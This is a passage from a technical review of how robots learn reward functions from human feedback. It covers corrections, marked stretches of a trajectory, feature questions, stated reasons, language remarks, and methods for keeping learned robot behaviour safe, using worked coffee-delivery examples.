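Mehta and Losey tested several combinations of feedback with 15 simulated people who taught a robot arm to carry coffee. With six inputs in total, corrections alone worked better than either demonstrations or comparisons alone, and a mixture of all three worked best. They credited the timing of corrections, which let the simulated person respond to what the robot had just learned.

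They then asked 15 real people to teach a robot arm one of three tasks, using two demonstrations, two corrections and two comparisons. The arm performed significantly better than it did with two of the alternative methods on all three tasks, and better than with the third on one. No group used only corrections, so the study doesn't show how much the corrections contributed. Two of the alternative methods also let participants correct part of the motion, but after two demonstrations the robot's behaviour was so far from what they wanted that they chose to demonstrate the whole task again. Corrections are therefore most useful when the robot already does most of the task well.

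A correction also does not show why the person made it. If a person straightens a tilted cup and the robot's only feature is its distance from the goal, the robot may infer that the person wanted a different distance. QuickLAP, a system by Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues (2026), combines corrections with spoken comments to resolve this ambiguity. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026) instead lets the person rearrange the scene, for example by moving a laptop out of the way, but this does not identify a specific part of the robot's motion.

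### What marking costs

*A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that researchers can measure the amount of feedback by the time each question takes as well as by the number of answers. None of these studies of marking measured how much time a mark adds to an answer. The PREDILECT experiment took about 25 minutes, but Holk and colleagues did not give separate times for people who wrote explanations and people who didn't. Karalus acknowledges that marking takes more mental effort and argues that it might also be less frustrating, but tested neither claim.

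If explanations halve the number of answers needed, as they did in the simulations, they save time only if an explained answer takes less than twice as long as an unexplained one. Typing a sentence would usually more than double the few seconds that Christiano and colleagues' contractors took per answer. The same sentence would add a much smaller share to the time needed to compare two 30-second trajectories.

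Asking about every stretch separately can be wasteful. Olsthoorn (2017), in *Segmented active reward learning*, compared ratings of whole trajectories with ratings of four separate stretches. A simulated arm had to pass through a certain point at a certain time, and a program gave the ratings. On average, the robot needed about 20 ratings of whole trajectories or 40 of stretches. It passed slightly closer to the point with whole trajectories (1.5 centimetres away, compared with 2.3), but the results varied too much for this difference to be reliable.

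However, the robot used 32 of the 40 stretch ratings to form a starting estimate for each stretch. After that, it asked only about the stretch containing the point, and it needed fewer further ratings than the robot that learned from whole trajectories. Letting a person indicate the important stretch at the start might avoid many of those initial ratings.

### When the mark is missing or in the wrong place

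A robot might assume that people approve of everything they leave unmarked. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested a similar assumption about physical corrections. Sixty people supervised a robot arm as it placed coloured shapes into matching holes, and could push it whenever they wanted. Without help, the robot would have succeeded in 75% of trials for half of the participants and in 25% for the other half.

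People supervising the less competent robot were more likely to withhold needed corrections, while those supervising the more competent one were more likely to make unnecessary corrections. The researchers had expected the opposite because they thought people would trust the more competent robot more. A missing correction is therefore weak evidence of approval, especially early in training, when the robot makes many mistakes. More precise corrections also took more physical effort, so a tired person may mark the right part of the trajectory but show a poor alternative.

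People marking a fault may disagree about where it begins. One viewer might start the bad stretch when the coffee arm turns towards the person, and another when the mug comes within half a metre. None of these studies reports how closely two people's marks agree. In an eight-step trajectory, placing one cut one step too late mislabels one action in eight. Cui and Niekum tested their method with up to 40% noise in the labels and found that lowering α improved the results. But real errors would cluster around the start and end of a fault, so the robot might repeatedly be taught wrongly about the same few moments.

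The cause of a fault can also come long before the visible harm. Suppose the arm grips the mug badly during the lift, and the coffee spills during the set-down. Most viewers would probably mark the set-down. That mark is useful for a reward function that scores what happens, because the person dislikes the spill itself. If the robot can predict that a bad grip leads to a spill, it will learn to grip the mug properly.

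The same mark would cause errors in Cui and Niekum's method, which treats labels as judgements of the robot's decisions. The robot may have set the mug down as well as it could with a bad grip, but the method would still treat those actions as mistakes. If the person labelled the lift as good, the method would also treat the bad grip as the best choice available. One person may mark the moment when something bad happened, while another marks the decision that made it likely. This resembles the difference between partial return and regret.

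PREDILECT gives some credit to earlier steps, but only within the highlighted stretch. If each step counts 0.9 times as much as the one after it, a step ten places before the last gets 35% of the last step's weight, and a grip made before the stretch gets none. Physical corrections can come too late, because a person can push the arm only after noticing that something is wrong. Once the mug starts to slip, moving the arm may not prevent the spill. An interface could ask for two marks, one where the harm happened and one where the robot should have acted differently, but none of these studies tested this.

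## Asking people for the feature or reason behind a choice

Marks and corrections show which stretch of a trajectory mattered to a person, but not which feature. A robot can find out by asking the person to name the feature or to explain their choice in their own words. PREDILECT uses such explanations to find stretches to highlight, while other methods use them to learn directly which features to reward.

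### Naming the feature that mattered

In each comparison, Basu and colleagues asked people which of two driving trajectories they preferred and which feature was most responsible for that preference. They chose from the features in the reward function, such as speed and distance to other cars.

The answer model assumes that people tend to name the feature that contributes most to the difference in reward. A feature's contribution is the size of its weight multiplied by how much the two trajectories differ in that feature:

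P(naming feature f) = exp(β × contribution of f) / (sum of exp(β × contribution) over all features)

In the report's first coffee example, the person chose B, which tilted the mug for two seconds, over A, which brought it close to them for two seconds. Three sets of weights explained the choice equally well. Suppose the person adds that closeness was the reason. The last column shows the robot's belief after both answers, assuming that it started with a probability of 1/3 for each set of weights and that β is 1.

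| Weight on closeness | Weight on tilt | Chance of choosing B | Chance of naming closeness | Belief after both answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | 88% | 88% | 47% |
| −2 | −1 | 88% | 88% | 47% |
| 0 | +1 | 88% | 12% | 6% |

The extra answer makes the bottom row, which would lead the robot to spill the coffee, much less likely. It does not separate the top two rows, so the robot still cannot tell whether tilt matters a little or not at all. (The paper's main formula keeps the sign of each weight, which would fit badly for features that people dislike. The calculation here uses the size of the weight, as the team did when estimating β.)

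The model also treats the two answers as independent once the weights are known, so someone can misjudge which trajectory is better and still give the robot useful information by naming the right feature.

In the small pilot, Basu and colleagues estimated β at 1.6 for ordinary comparisons and 5.65 when people also answered feature questions. At 5.65, a person picks the better of two options that differ by one unit of reward more than 99% of the time, compared with 83% at 1.6. But to make the feature answers more useful, the algorithm also selected pairs that differed in only a few features, and Basu and colleagues point out that these may be easier to compare. Users agreed that the feature questions helped them compare, rating that statement 6 out of 7 on average.

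In the main study, ten students each answered 20 questions that also asked for the feature behind their choice and 20 that did not. The researchers then used each of the two learned rewards to plan driving in ten new scenes. Participants preferred the driving based on feature questions 74% of the time. The study matched the number of questions but not the time spent answering them.

Participants could skip the feature part if they were unsure. In a simulation with one set of true weights, the probability that the robot assigned to those weights after 40 questions was 0.012 without this option and 0.016 with it. But the probability fell to 0.003 when the algorithm also predicted when people would skip. Basu and colleagues suspected that volume removal, their rule for choosing questions, worked badly with this more realistic model of the person.

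Feature questions only work if people understand the features and the right one is on the list. If noise were not listed, a person who disliked the noise of the coffee arm would have to skip the question or name another feature, such as speed. Naming speed would mislead the robot about the reason for the person's choice.

### Making the reward depend on the stated reason

Hwang and colleagues use reasons in ordinary language, so nobody has to write a list of features. Their method, ReCouPLe, is meant to prevent causal confusion, such as learning to reward a box for being red when the person chose it for being large. It works in four steps:

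1. A language model converts the task description and the reason into two vectors (lists of numbers) of the same length. Training does not change this model.
2. Another network converts each trajectory into a vector of that length. The trajectory's reward is the dot product of this vector and the task vector, which means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results.
3. ReCouPLe splits the trajectory's vector into a component that points in the direction of the reason and a remainder at right angles to it. Each contributes a share of the reward.
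4. Training applies the standard choice formula to the reason's share alone. It also penalises any difference between the two trajectories in the remainder's share.

The split in step 3 is an ordinary projection:

component along the reason = (trajectory · reason) / (reason · reason) × reason

remainder = trajectory − component along the reason

Suppose the vectors have only two entries, size and redness. The task vector is (1, 1), and the vector for the reason "because it is larger" is (1, 0). Early in training, the network represents picking up the large red box as (1, 1) and picking up the small blue box as (0, 0).

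| | Large red box | Small blue box | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason's share of the reward (size) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Remainder's share (redness) | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Ordinary training could fit the person's choice by increasing the difference in either size or redness. ReCouPLe increases the size difference and shrinks the redness difference towards zero, so the robot learns to prefer a large blue box to a small red one. Real vectors have many more entries, and no single entry represents size or colour. The full method also has a term that stops the reason's share from making up the whole reward.

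To test this, Hwang and colleagues simulated a robot arm with two cubes on a table. A program always preferred the trajectory that handled the larger cube and gave the cube's size as the reason. During training, the larger cube was always red in the picking task and always blue in the placing task. They then swapped the colours and measured how often the learned reward still ranked the preferred trajectory higher.

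| Training method | Picking, colours swapped | Placing, colours swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons only | 60% | 82% |
| Comparisons, with reasons as an extra training target | 62% | 80% |
| ReCouPLe | 82% | 94% |
| ReCouPLe, looser version | 63% | 81% |

All four methods scored at least 94% before the swap. The looser version lets the share from the rest of the trajectory differ between the two trajectories, as long as the reason's share differs more. It hardly helped in this test. Adding the reasons as a training target hardly helped either. The reasons were useful here only when training also kept the rest of the trajectory from explaining the choice.

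ReCouPLe's advantage in the picking task was larger when the network learned from camera images, with ReCouPLe scoring 71% and comparisons alone scoring 17%. The advantage was smaller with four tasks instead of two and no images, and ReCouPLe did slightly worse than comparisons alone at pulling a cube. ReCouPLe still scored 78% in the picking task when only a quarter of the comparisons included a reason.

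In another test, the researchers trained the reward on three tasks (pushing an object, pushing it around a wall, and picking it up and placing it behind a wall) and tested it on picking and placing without a wall. ReCouPLe ranked 66% of pairs in the new task correctly, compared with 55% for a reward trained on comparisons alone. Guessing would get 50%, so some of what the network had learned transferred.

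A program generated every reason in these experiments from the true reward, so the results show what a robot can do with accurate reasons. People may give a reason that sounds sensible but had little to do with their choice. ReCouPLe would then tie the reward to the wrong feature more strongly than ordinary training would.

The method also depends on how the language model relates the reason to the task. Combining steps 2 and 3 gives:

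reason's share = (trajectory · reason) × (reason · task) / (reason · reason)

If the reason and task vectors are nearly at right angles, the reason's share stays close to zero for most trajectories. In the cube experiment, both texts mentioned the larger cube. A reason such as "it kept away from my face" has much less in common with "carry the mug to the table", so the method might work less well with it.

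Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026), in *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, used people's reasons as an extra training target. They collected 350 comparisons between trajectories of a simulated off-road robot driving to a goal among obstacles. For each choice, the annotator also selected one or more tags to explain it, such as "safe clearance" or "shorter path". They trained a neural network to predict both the choices and the tags. Some versions also used *regularisation*, an extra loss term that discourages large rewards and sudden changes from one step to the next.

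The researchers then trained policies on a mixture of the learned reward and a hand-written task reward. Three annotators compared the resulting trajectories without knowing which policy had produced them.

| Reward network trained with | Reached the goal safely | Preferred by annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Choices only | 65% | 23% |
| Choices and tags | 68% | 67% |
| Choices and regularisation | 82% | 82% |
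| Choices, tags and regularisation | 73% | 80% |

The tags clearly helped when there was no regularisation, but regularisation without tags did at least as well. When the learned reward was given half as much weight in the mixture, annotators preferred all three improved versions about equally often (65 to 68%, compared with 33% for choices only). The tags may therefore have helped partly by regularising the reward, and not only by showing the robot what people cared about. The method doesn't force the reward to depend on the tagged feature, so the network could correctly predict the tag "safe clearance" and still base its reward on something else.

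### Telling people which feature to judge

A robot can also name a feature and ask the person to judge it. Merker and colleagues use this approach when a person has demonstrated a task but neglected some features. The approach builds on their earlier paper, *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), which introduced a way to detect neglected features from statistical patterns in the demonstrations. A language model also picks out features irrelevant to the task, such as a coffee cup's distance from an apple.

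The earlier approach was to ask for more demonstrations. In the new one, the robot corrects its belief about the weights before asking for comparisons. It keeps what it learned about the well-taught features, discards what it learned about the neglected ones, and assumes the weights of irrelevant features are close to zero. Questions about the neglected features then have higher information gain, because the robot is most uncertain about them.

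Discarding a misleading belief can reduce the number of questions a robot needs to ask. Suppose careless demonstrations have left the coffee robot 90% sure of the hasty weights, although the person is cautious. If the person chooses the detour over the direct path, the robot's belief in the cautious weights rises from 0.10 to 0.45, and a second such answer raises it to 0.86. If the robot first resets its belief to 0.50, one such answer raises it to 0.88.

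Merker and colleagues tested this in two simulated scenes, one with a coffee cup and one with a sharp utensil near a stove. They measured the true reward of the trajectories that each method ranked highest. Averaged over 20 combinations of scene and neglected features, the corrected belief beat standard active learning by 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten. The largest gain was 30.8%, after four questions in the stove scene, when the neglected features were the distance to the person and whether the utensil pointed at them. But if the robot wrongly infers that the person neglected a feature, it discards useful information.

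The robot can also tell the person which feature it is unsure about and ask them to focus on it. It then treats the answer as a judgement about that feature alone by setting the rationality coefficients of all other features to zero.

Twelve people tried all four combinations: the original or corrected belief, each with or without this message. For each combination, they answered ten questions in each of two coffee tasks. The corrected belief and the message each significantly improved the learned reward (both p < 0.001), by similar amounts. Using both helped more than the sum of their separate effects, and this interaction was also significant (p = 0.002).

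The message made the questions easier to answer and their purpose clearer. It also reduced the average workload rating from about 25 to 17 on a scale from 0 to 100. Merker and colleagues compared these ratings with those of 12 other people who had given new demonstrations by moving a robot arm. Comparisons were much less physically demanding (3.8 compared with 31.7), but the difference in overall workload was not significant.

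The study tested the method under favourable conditions. A program provided the careless demonstrations, the robot was given the exact feature those demonstrations neglected, and the researchers told participants what to prefer, as in the CRED study. People who are still working out what they want may find the message less helpful.

### Learning one feature without its trade-offs

An answer about one feature cannot show how much of another the person would give up for it. Suppose someone cares equally about keeping the coffee away from the laptop and away from themselves, with a weight of 0.7 on each distance. From demonstrations, the robot has learned the weight on distance to the laptop but nothing about the weight on distance to the person. If it then asks only about distance to the person, the answers will show that more distance is better, but not how much distance to the laptop the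 person would give up to get it.

In Merker and colleagues' simulations, this eventually made the learned reward worse. When the demonstrations had neglected only one feature, directed answers improved performance for the first few questions, but then it declined. The cause was the cap on the weights, whose squares can add up to at most 1. If the weight on distance to the person grows to 0.9, the weight on distance to the laptop can be at most 0.44. The robot may then carry the cup over the laptop just to stay slightly further from the person.

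This problem did not appear in the human study after ten questions, even though each task had only one neglected feature. One possible reason is that the simulated people could weigh all the features at once without help, while real people found this harder and gained more from the message.

Participants disagreed about the message. Some found teaching the robot easier when they knew what it was unsure about. One didn't know how much priority to give the named feature, and another liked deciding for themselves how to balance the features. On average, participants ranked the versions with the message higher, but the difference was not statistically significant.

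Merker and colleagues suggest widening the person's attention as the robot learns, but have not tested when or how to do so. In the coffee example, the robot could first ask about distance to the person. It could then show two paths that trade off that distance against distance to the laptop, without telling the person what to focus on.

*Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) lets people describe aspects such as speed, safety or smoothness in their own words, and then compare the same two trajectories on each one. A single reward model learns from all these answers, using the description of each aspect as an input. Someone can therefore say that trajectory A was safer but B was faster, which a single overall choice would not record. However, the answers cannot show how much speed the person would give up for safety.

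### Showing people the differences

People may also choose badly because they miss something. In *FARPLS*, Lyu, Das and colleagues (2024) interviewed 12 people who had compared videos of a robot arm moving cans. One had not noticed a minor collision between a can and the table. Others had trouble deciding what to look for, or how much a long path should matter when they didn't know how long the paths usually were.

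The team then built an interface that adds buttons and charts to the two videos. The buttons take the viewer to moments such as a collision, the can's highest point or its release. The charts show features for which one of the trajectories is unusual, along with the typical range. The interface starts with clearly different pairs and occasionally repeats an earlier one. If the person's answer has changed, it suggests taking a break.

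Lyu and colleagues compared this interface with a plain one in a study of 42 people. Half used each interface, and everyone judged 105 different pairs and ten repeats. People using the new interface gave the same answer both times for 89% of the repeated pairs, versus 79% with the plain one. They also took longer, about 16 seconds per pair instead of 12, but did not report a significantly higher mental load.

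Of the 21 people with the plain interface, 18 overlooked power use and 14 overlooked contact force, neither of which is visible in a video. Seven overlooked speed. Yet this group was not significantly less confident in its answers, so a person's confidence may not show that they have missed something.

The study cannot show which part of the interface improved consistency, because the plain version lacked all three of the buttons, the charts and the special ordering of pairs. Lyu and colleagues also did not train a reward function on the answers. More consistent answers are not necessarily closer to what people want, since someone who always chose by the most noticeable chart would be very consistent. A chart may also change which feature decides the choice. One participant said he would use features such as power use to break ties when the features he cared about most were similar. If he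 would never notice power use in a robot at home, the interface could teach the robot a preference that matters little to him.

### Saying what should change

People can also give feedback on a single trajectory by saying how it should change. *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback* describes a robot that learns from remarks such as "move farther from the stove". The researchers first train it on pairs of trajectories with sentences that describe how they differ. It learns to represent both as vectors, so that adding a sentence's vector to a trajectory's vector gives the vector of an imagined trajectory with that change:

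improved trajectory = trajectory shown + sentence

The robot then learns two things from each remark. First, the person prefers the improved trajectory to the one they saw, which works like an ordinary comparison. Second, the person mentioned the stove rather than speed or height, so they probably value that change more than the others. The robot therefore learns to score the requested change above the changes that other remarks would have requested. This gives it some information about the person's priorities, which answers naming a single feature don't provide. In simulation, using both kinds of comparison generally worked better than using either alone.

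Ten people used the language method to teach a real robot arm to pick up a spoon without passing over a pan. Each person gave 20 remarks and separately answered 20 comparisons. In a survey, they rated the language method 23.9% higher on average. Each remark took 11.3% less time than a comparison, even with typing, because people watched only one trajectory. Nine people found the language method time-efficient, while one found comparisons time-efficient. However, eight found comparisons convenient, and six found the language method convenient.

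Participants rated the best trajectory under each learned reward, and their ratings over the session were significantly higher for rewards learned from language. But the comparisons used random pairs, so choosing the pairs better might have reduced the gap.

In *Active Reward Learning and Iterative Trajectory Improvement from Comparative Language Feedback*, Hirota, Yang and colleagues (2025) extended the method by using information gain to choose which trajectory to show, which made learning faster in simulation. In a study with ten people, survey ratings were 8.31% higher than with random trajectories, but ratings of the learned behaviour did not differ significantly. The robot had only 32 trajectories to choose from and showed 20 of them, so the two methods must have shown many of the same ones.

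The language method needs considerable preparation. For the spoon task, the researchers collected 321 trajectories and paired them with 496 sentences about speed, distance to the pan and success at picking up the spoon. The robot may not understand remarks about objects missing from this data. Hirota and colleagues also note that people often speak less precisely than these sentences do. For example, someone might tell a robot to be careful around a stove without saying whether it should slow down or keep its distance.

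A person who comments on a feature also may not say when the change should happen. For "move farther from the stove", the robot can often work this out, because only part of the motion is near the stove. But if the person in the chair says "move slower" because the coffee arm rushed past them, the robot may also slow down during the lift and the set-down. The person could say "slow down when you pass me", but the robot was trained mostly on sentences describing how whole trajectories differ in one feature, so it might miss "when you pass me".

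## Safe behaviour in robots that learn from comparisons

If the coffee robot misunderstands "move slower" and also slows down during the lift, it only wastes time, but if it misjudges how much the person minds a hot mug near their face, it could burn them. A learned reward function does not rule this out, because it scores trajectories without excluding any.

One reason is that danger is often brief. Suppose the robot has learned a penalty of 1 for every second a delivery takes and 10 for every second the mug is within ten centimetres of the person's face.

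| | Duration | Time near the face | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide path | 20 seconds | 0 seconds | −20 |
| Direct path | 12 seconds | 0.5 seconds | −17 |

The robot takes the direct path because the eight seconds it saves outweigh half a second of danger. A penalty above 16 per second would make it take the detour instead. But if the mug spent only a tenth of a second near the face, the penalty would have to exceed 80 per second, and a longer detour would require an even higher one.

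Dangerous clips are also rare. If one clip in 100 is dangerous, only about four of 200 random pairs will include one. The robot then has to learn how bad the danger is from those four answers, and accuracy on held-out answers may not show whether it has succeeded. *Goodhart in the Planner* (Bakshi and Bose, 2026) found that searching harder for trajectories with high learned reward cut the true reward by up to 76%, even though the learned rewards predicted 75 to 97% of held-out answers.

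### Why a robot needs examples of bad behaviour

More comparisons of dangerous behaviour would help, but researchers can't have a real arm push hot coffee into someone's face to collect them. Leaving bad behaviour out of the training data causes a different problem. *Position* (Tian, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) tested three general reward models that had learned little from real robot failures. ReWind learned from successful demonstrations and altered copies of them. Dopamine is a vision-language model further trained on estimates of task progress. GVL prompts a general-purpose model, here GPT-5, to score a video.

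The researchers compared the models' rankings with those of people who had run and scored real robots. Guessing would match people's rankings on 50% of pairs. The models matched them on 72 to 77% of pairs when the task was to pick up and place an object, but on 52 to 62% when the robot had to use a tool.

The models tended to give rewards that were too high. In one video, a robot had to lift a lid with two hands and put it on the table without hitting a bowl. The lid hit the bowl, but all three models gave the attempt a high reward. A person comparing this attempt with a collision-free one would probably choose based on the collision, but the models missed it because the robot otherwise seemed to be making progress.

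Tian and colleagues then added examples of failures to GVL's prompt. Written descriptions made little difference, but videos of real failures improved accuracy by about 8% on simple tasks. On the hardest tasks, the prompt also had to include a score for each moment of a failed attempt, to show where the reward should drop. These scores improved accuracy by about 10%. To get them, the researchers had GVL score each pair of attempts ten times, kept the scores that agreed with the person's choice, and used the rejected attempt's scores as the example. The failures came from the same tasks as the test, so the gains could be smaller on a task with no recorded failures.

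Better sensors might also help, since a camera cannot measure force or heat. But missing sensors do not fully explain the models' mistakes, because the people in this study could recognise the failures without such measurements. A reward model could also report how uncertain it is, but Tian and colleagues reply that data containing only successes cannot show how often a model approves of failures.

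One proposal is to use accidents that happen during ordinary testing rather than stage them. Robots already drop and bump into things in these tests, but researchers usually filter those attempts out of the datasets they publish. Keeping them would provide many examples of minor accidents, such as spilled coffee, but hopefully very few of serious injuries, such as burns.

### Simulated danger

Researchers can simulate a robot arm hitting a person's face as many times as they need, and people can compare the clips. However, simulators are least reliable for some of the situations that matter most, such as contact, soft materials and rare events. If the simulated coffee is too thick, for example, the robot may learn that it can turn quickly without spilling any. Tian and colleagues therefore want to combine simulation with real failures. Each real failure would help improve the simulator, which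 would then generate more varied failures for training the reward model.

Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, used a learned simulator. They tested their method, DROPJ, on a car-racing video game, which stood in for the real world. Driving onto the grass counted as unsafe. The method has four steps:

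1. Record many drives in the game and train a world model on them. The researchers recorded 600, most of them safe.
2. Have a person drive inside the world model for about five minutes, sometimes leaving the road on purpose.
3. Show the person pairs of short clips from these drives and ask whether each clip is safe. If both are, ask which one they prefer.
4. Train a reward network on the answers. The car then tries out many possible sequences of actions in the world model and follows the one with the highest predicted reward.

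The safety questions act as reasons, called *justifications*, for the choices. If only one clip is safe, training pushes the predicted probability of choosing it towards 100%. If both are safe, training aims for only 75% for the preferred clip. Under the standard choice formula, a reward difference of 1.1 gives 75%, so training doesn't push the rewards of two safe clips further apart than that. No finite difference gives 100%, so training keeps pushing the rewards of safe and unsafe clips apart. This gives safety priority, but the penalty for danger remains finite, and enough reward elsewhere can still outweigh it.

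After 500 questions, the car trained with safety questions spent significantly less time on the grass than cars trained without them. It also collected less reward than the best of those cars, partly because it slowed down for turns. Safety questions took an average of 7.9 seconds per pair, compared with 7.4 for ordinary comparisons that allowed "equal" as an answer. A car trained by ordinary reinforcement learning directly in the game spent about 50,000 steps on the grass while learning.

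The method depends heavily on correct answers about safety. When the researchers changed 60% of the answers about pairs of safe clips, the car still stayed almost entirely on the road. But when they changed answers about pairs that contained an unsafe clip, its driving broke down once more than 15% were wrong. A second person answering the same questions disagreed with the first on about 2% of the pairs involving danger and 23% of the others, excluding pairs that either person skipped. The low disagreement about danger is reassuring for this game, where anyone can see the grass, but people might disagree more about how close a mug can safely come to a face.

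The world model also produced some clips with visual errors, which is partly why both people skipped 172 of 600 pairs. The world model can learn what unsafe behaviour looks like only if the recordings include some. Kazantzidis and colleagues suggest controlled accidents, such as having a robot drop plastic cups instead of porcelain ones.

In a harder version with potholes and other cars, the designer could set a separate weight for each hazard. Weighting the grass more heavily than the potholes kept the car on the road but made it hit more potholes. Reducing the weight on collisions with other cars also made the car hit more potholes, because the collisions pushed it into them.

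### Comparing paths that nobody has to drive

People can sometimes judge from a drawing whether a path is dangerous. *CHOP* (Seneviratne, An and colleagues, 2026) used recordings of people steering mobile robots. Because a recorded path may not be the best one, *CHOP* drew four paths on each camera image: the recorded path, two copies rotated to the left and right, and a longer or shorter path based on which side an annotator thought was better.

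Eight annotators chose the safer or more appropriate path in each pair. Each of the 187,920 images had six possible pairs, which produced about 1.1 million comparisons. Two annotators judged each scene and agreed 79% of the time.

The team used the answers to improve three existing navigation policies in two ways. The simpler method trained each policy to imitate the path that won the most comparisons. The other method trained a reward network on all the comparisons, then adjusted each policy to earn more reward without moving too far from its original behaviour. The table compares the average results for the three policies with those of versions trained to imitate the recorded paths.

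| | Recorded paths | Winning paths | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-collisions on test images | 4,391 | 2,321 | 2,166 |
| Real runs that reached the goal | 20% | 49% | 56% |
| Collisions or human interventions per real run | 0.96 | 0.53 | 0.21 |

The real-world runs used a four-legged robot indoors, with people walking towards it. Each combination of policy, training method and scene had only five runs, and the gains were uneven. One policy, ViNT, had slightly more collisions and interventions after learning from the winning paths than after learning from the recorded ones.

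Nobody had to follow the paths, so the annotators could safely reject one that led into a wall. But the paths were lines on still images, which do not show how fast the robot will move or where a pedestrian will go next. Seneviratne and colleagues also discarded every comparison in which an annotator answered "both bad". Those answers could have taught the reward network that some paths are unacceptable, and not just worse than others. The researchers report fewer collisions, but their method cannot guarantee that a given path is safe.

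### Safety rules that comparisons cannot override

A designer who wants such a promise can write the safety rule separately and let comparisons decide everything else. Karagulle, Vasile and Ozay (2025), in *Safe and Optimal Learning from Preferences via Weighted Temporal Logic*, do this with *signal temporal logic*, a formal language for rules about measurements that change over time. For the coffee arm, one rule could be:

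always (distance to the person ≥ 0.5 metres)

The logic also measures how well a trajectory satisfies the rule. At each moment, the margin is the distance minus 0.5, which is negative if the mug is too close. The *weighted* version multiplies each margin by a positive weight and takes the smallest result:

score = smallest value of wₜ × (distance at time t − 0.5)

A positive score means that the trajectory obeys the rule throughout, and a negative score means that it breaks the rule at least once. The score is the smallest weighted margin, and a positive weight never changes a margin's sign, so a single negative margin makes the score negative. Every safe trajectory therefore scores above every unsafe one, whatever weights the robot learns.

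The table compares three paths for the coffee arm, measured once in each stage.

| | Margin at lift | Margin at pass | Margin at set-down | Sum of margins | Score, all weights 1 | Score, weight 0.3 on the pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, but tight at the pass | 1.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 2.1 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| Safe, but tight at the lift | 0.05 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Too close at the pass | 2.0 | −0.1 | 2.0 | 3.9 | −0.10 | −0.03 |

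Scoring each path by its smallest margin puts the unsafe path last. Adding up the margins would favour it, because it keeps its distance during the lift and the set-down. Comparisons can still change the order of the two safe paths. If the person prefers the path with more room at the pass, lowering the weight on the pass to 0.3 puts that path first. For safe paths, a smaller weight makes a moment more important, because the score is the smallest product of weight and margin. If the person chooses the unsafe path over a safe one, no set of weights can reproduce that choice, so it has no effect on what the robot learns.

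Rules can also have several parts. "And" takes the smaller of two weighted scores, while "or" and "eventually" take the largest, so a positive score still means that the trajectory satisfies the whole rule. The robot can then learn from comparisons how much each sub-task matters, as well as each moment.

Earlier versions of the method searched for weights by random sampling or gradient descent, which could miss the best ones. The best weights are hard to find because the formula multiplies them by the margins. Karagulle and colleagues take logarithms, which turn these products into sums that a standard solver can handle. Logarithms do not work for negative numbers, so the researchers first remove the parts of the calculation whose sign differs from the final score's. For the unsafe path, this removes the lift and the set-down, since a positive margin cannot be the smallest when another is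 negative. If the remaining values are negative, the method uses the logarithms of their absolute values and reverses the order.

The guarantee covers only the rule as written. A rule about distance does not prevent the arm from spilling coffee on the floor. A robot that misjudges the position of the person's face by 20 centimetres can also give an unsafe path a positive score. The guarantee applies only to how the robot ranks paths, so if the person leans forward and every available path breaks the rule, the highest-ranked path will break it too, unless the designer has programmed the arm to stop. Karagulle and colleagues acknowledge that writing the rules takes expertise, and suggest that language models could help translate them from ordinary language.

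The first test of the method used a simulated robot that had to visit one of two areas and then a third, without entering an unsafe square in the middle. The method learned weights from five comparisons, then again after one answer was reversed, and again after all five were reversed. The robot took a different path each time. This shows that the weights respond to small changes in the answers, but the test did not measure whether people liked the resulting paths.

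Their other experiment used Formula 1 results instead of human preferences. The formula described a good race in terms of starting position, laps completed, lap times, pit stops and the gap to the car in front. The researchers learned its weights from three races at Monza and tested them on the 2025 race. Among drivers who finished, the learned weights put 81.7% of pairs in the right order, compared with 82.5% for weights found by random sampling. With all drivers included, the figures were 85.3% and 78.8%. When the researchers removed lap times from the formula, accuracy with all drivers rose to 90.2% on the training races but fell to 64.7% on the 2025 race. This shows how much the result can depend on what the expert puts in the formula, although the experiment did not involve safety.

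### Safety preferences pooled from many people

If nobody can write the rule, a robot might learn it from what many people have in common. One person may want their coffee quickly and another may want the arm to move slowly, but neither wants to be burned. Lin and Brown (2026), in *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, worked out when a single reward function trained on everyone's answers still reflects this shared concern.

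The proof uses the *Borda count*, a voting method that scores each option by how many others it beats, averaged over the voters. Earlier research showed that, with unlimited answers, a reward learned with the standard choice formula from people with different preferences ranks trajectories by their Borda counts. If everyone prefers one trajectory to another, the preferred one must have the higher count, because for each person it beats the other trajectory and everything that trajectory beats.

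Suppose each trajectory has L steps, and a person's tastes can add or subtract at most r units of reward per step. Tastes can then favour an unsafe trajectory over a safe one by at most 2 × L × r. If a single unsafe step lowers everyone's reward by more than that, everyone will prefer every safe trajectory to every unsafe one. When r is 1, this penalty has to exceed 20 for trajectories of ten steps and 200 for trajectories of 100 steps, so a penalty that is large enough for short trajectories may be too small for long ones.

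The table shows what happens if this condition fails. Suppose 80% of the answers come from people who like fast deliveries, and the rest from people who like slow ones. Each number is how many of the other three trajectories a given trajectory beats on average.

| | Everyone puts safety first | Fans of speed put speed first |
|---|---|---|
| Safe and fast | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Safe and slow | 2.2 | 1.4 |
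| Unsafe and fast | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| Unsafe and slow | 0.2 | 0.2 |

In the last column, the unsafe fast delivery ranks above the safe slow one, even though the other 20% of the answers still put safety first. The safe slow delivery would still rank higher if people who prefer speed gave less than 75% of the answers.

The majority's tastes cause problems even when everyone puts safety first. Lin and Brown prove that once one group gives a large enough share of the answers, the learned reward ranks all trajectories exactly as that group would. A designer who adds this reward to a new task, hoping to make it safer, also adds the majority's preference for speed.

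In Lin and Brown's alternative, the robot learns a set of skills, each of which reflects the tastes of some of the people. For a new task, it chooses only which skill to use at each moment. Switching between skills should be safe if every skill avoids danger, and Lin and Brown prove this for perfectly learned skills.

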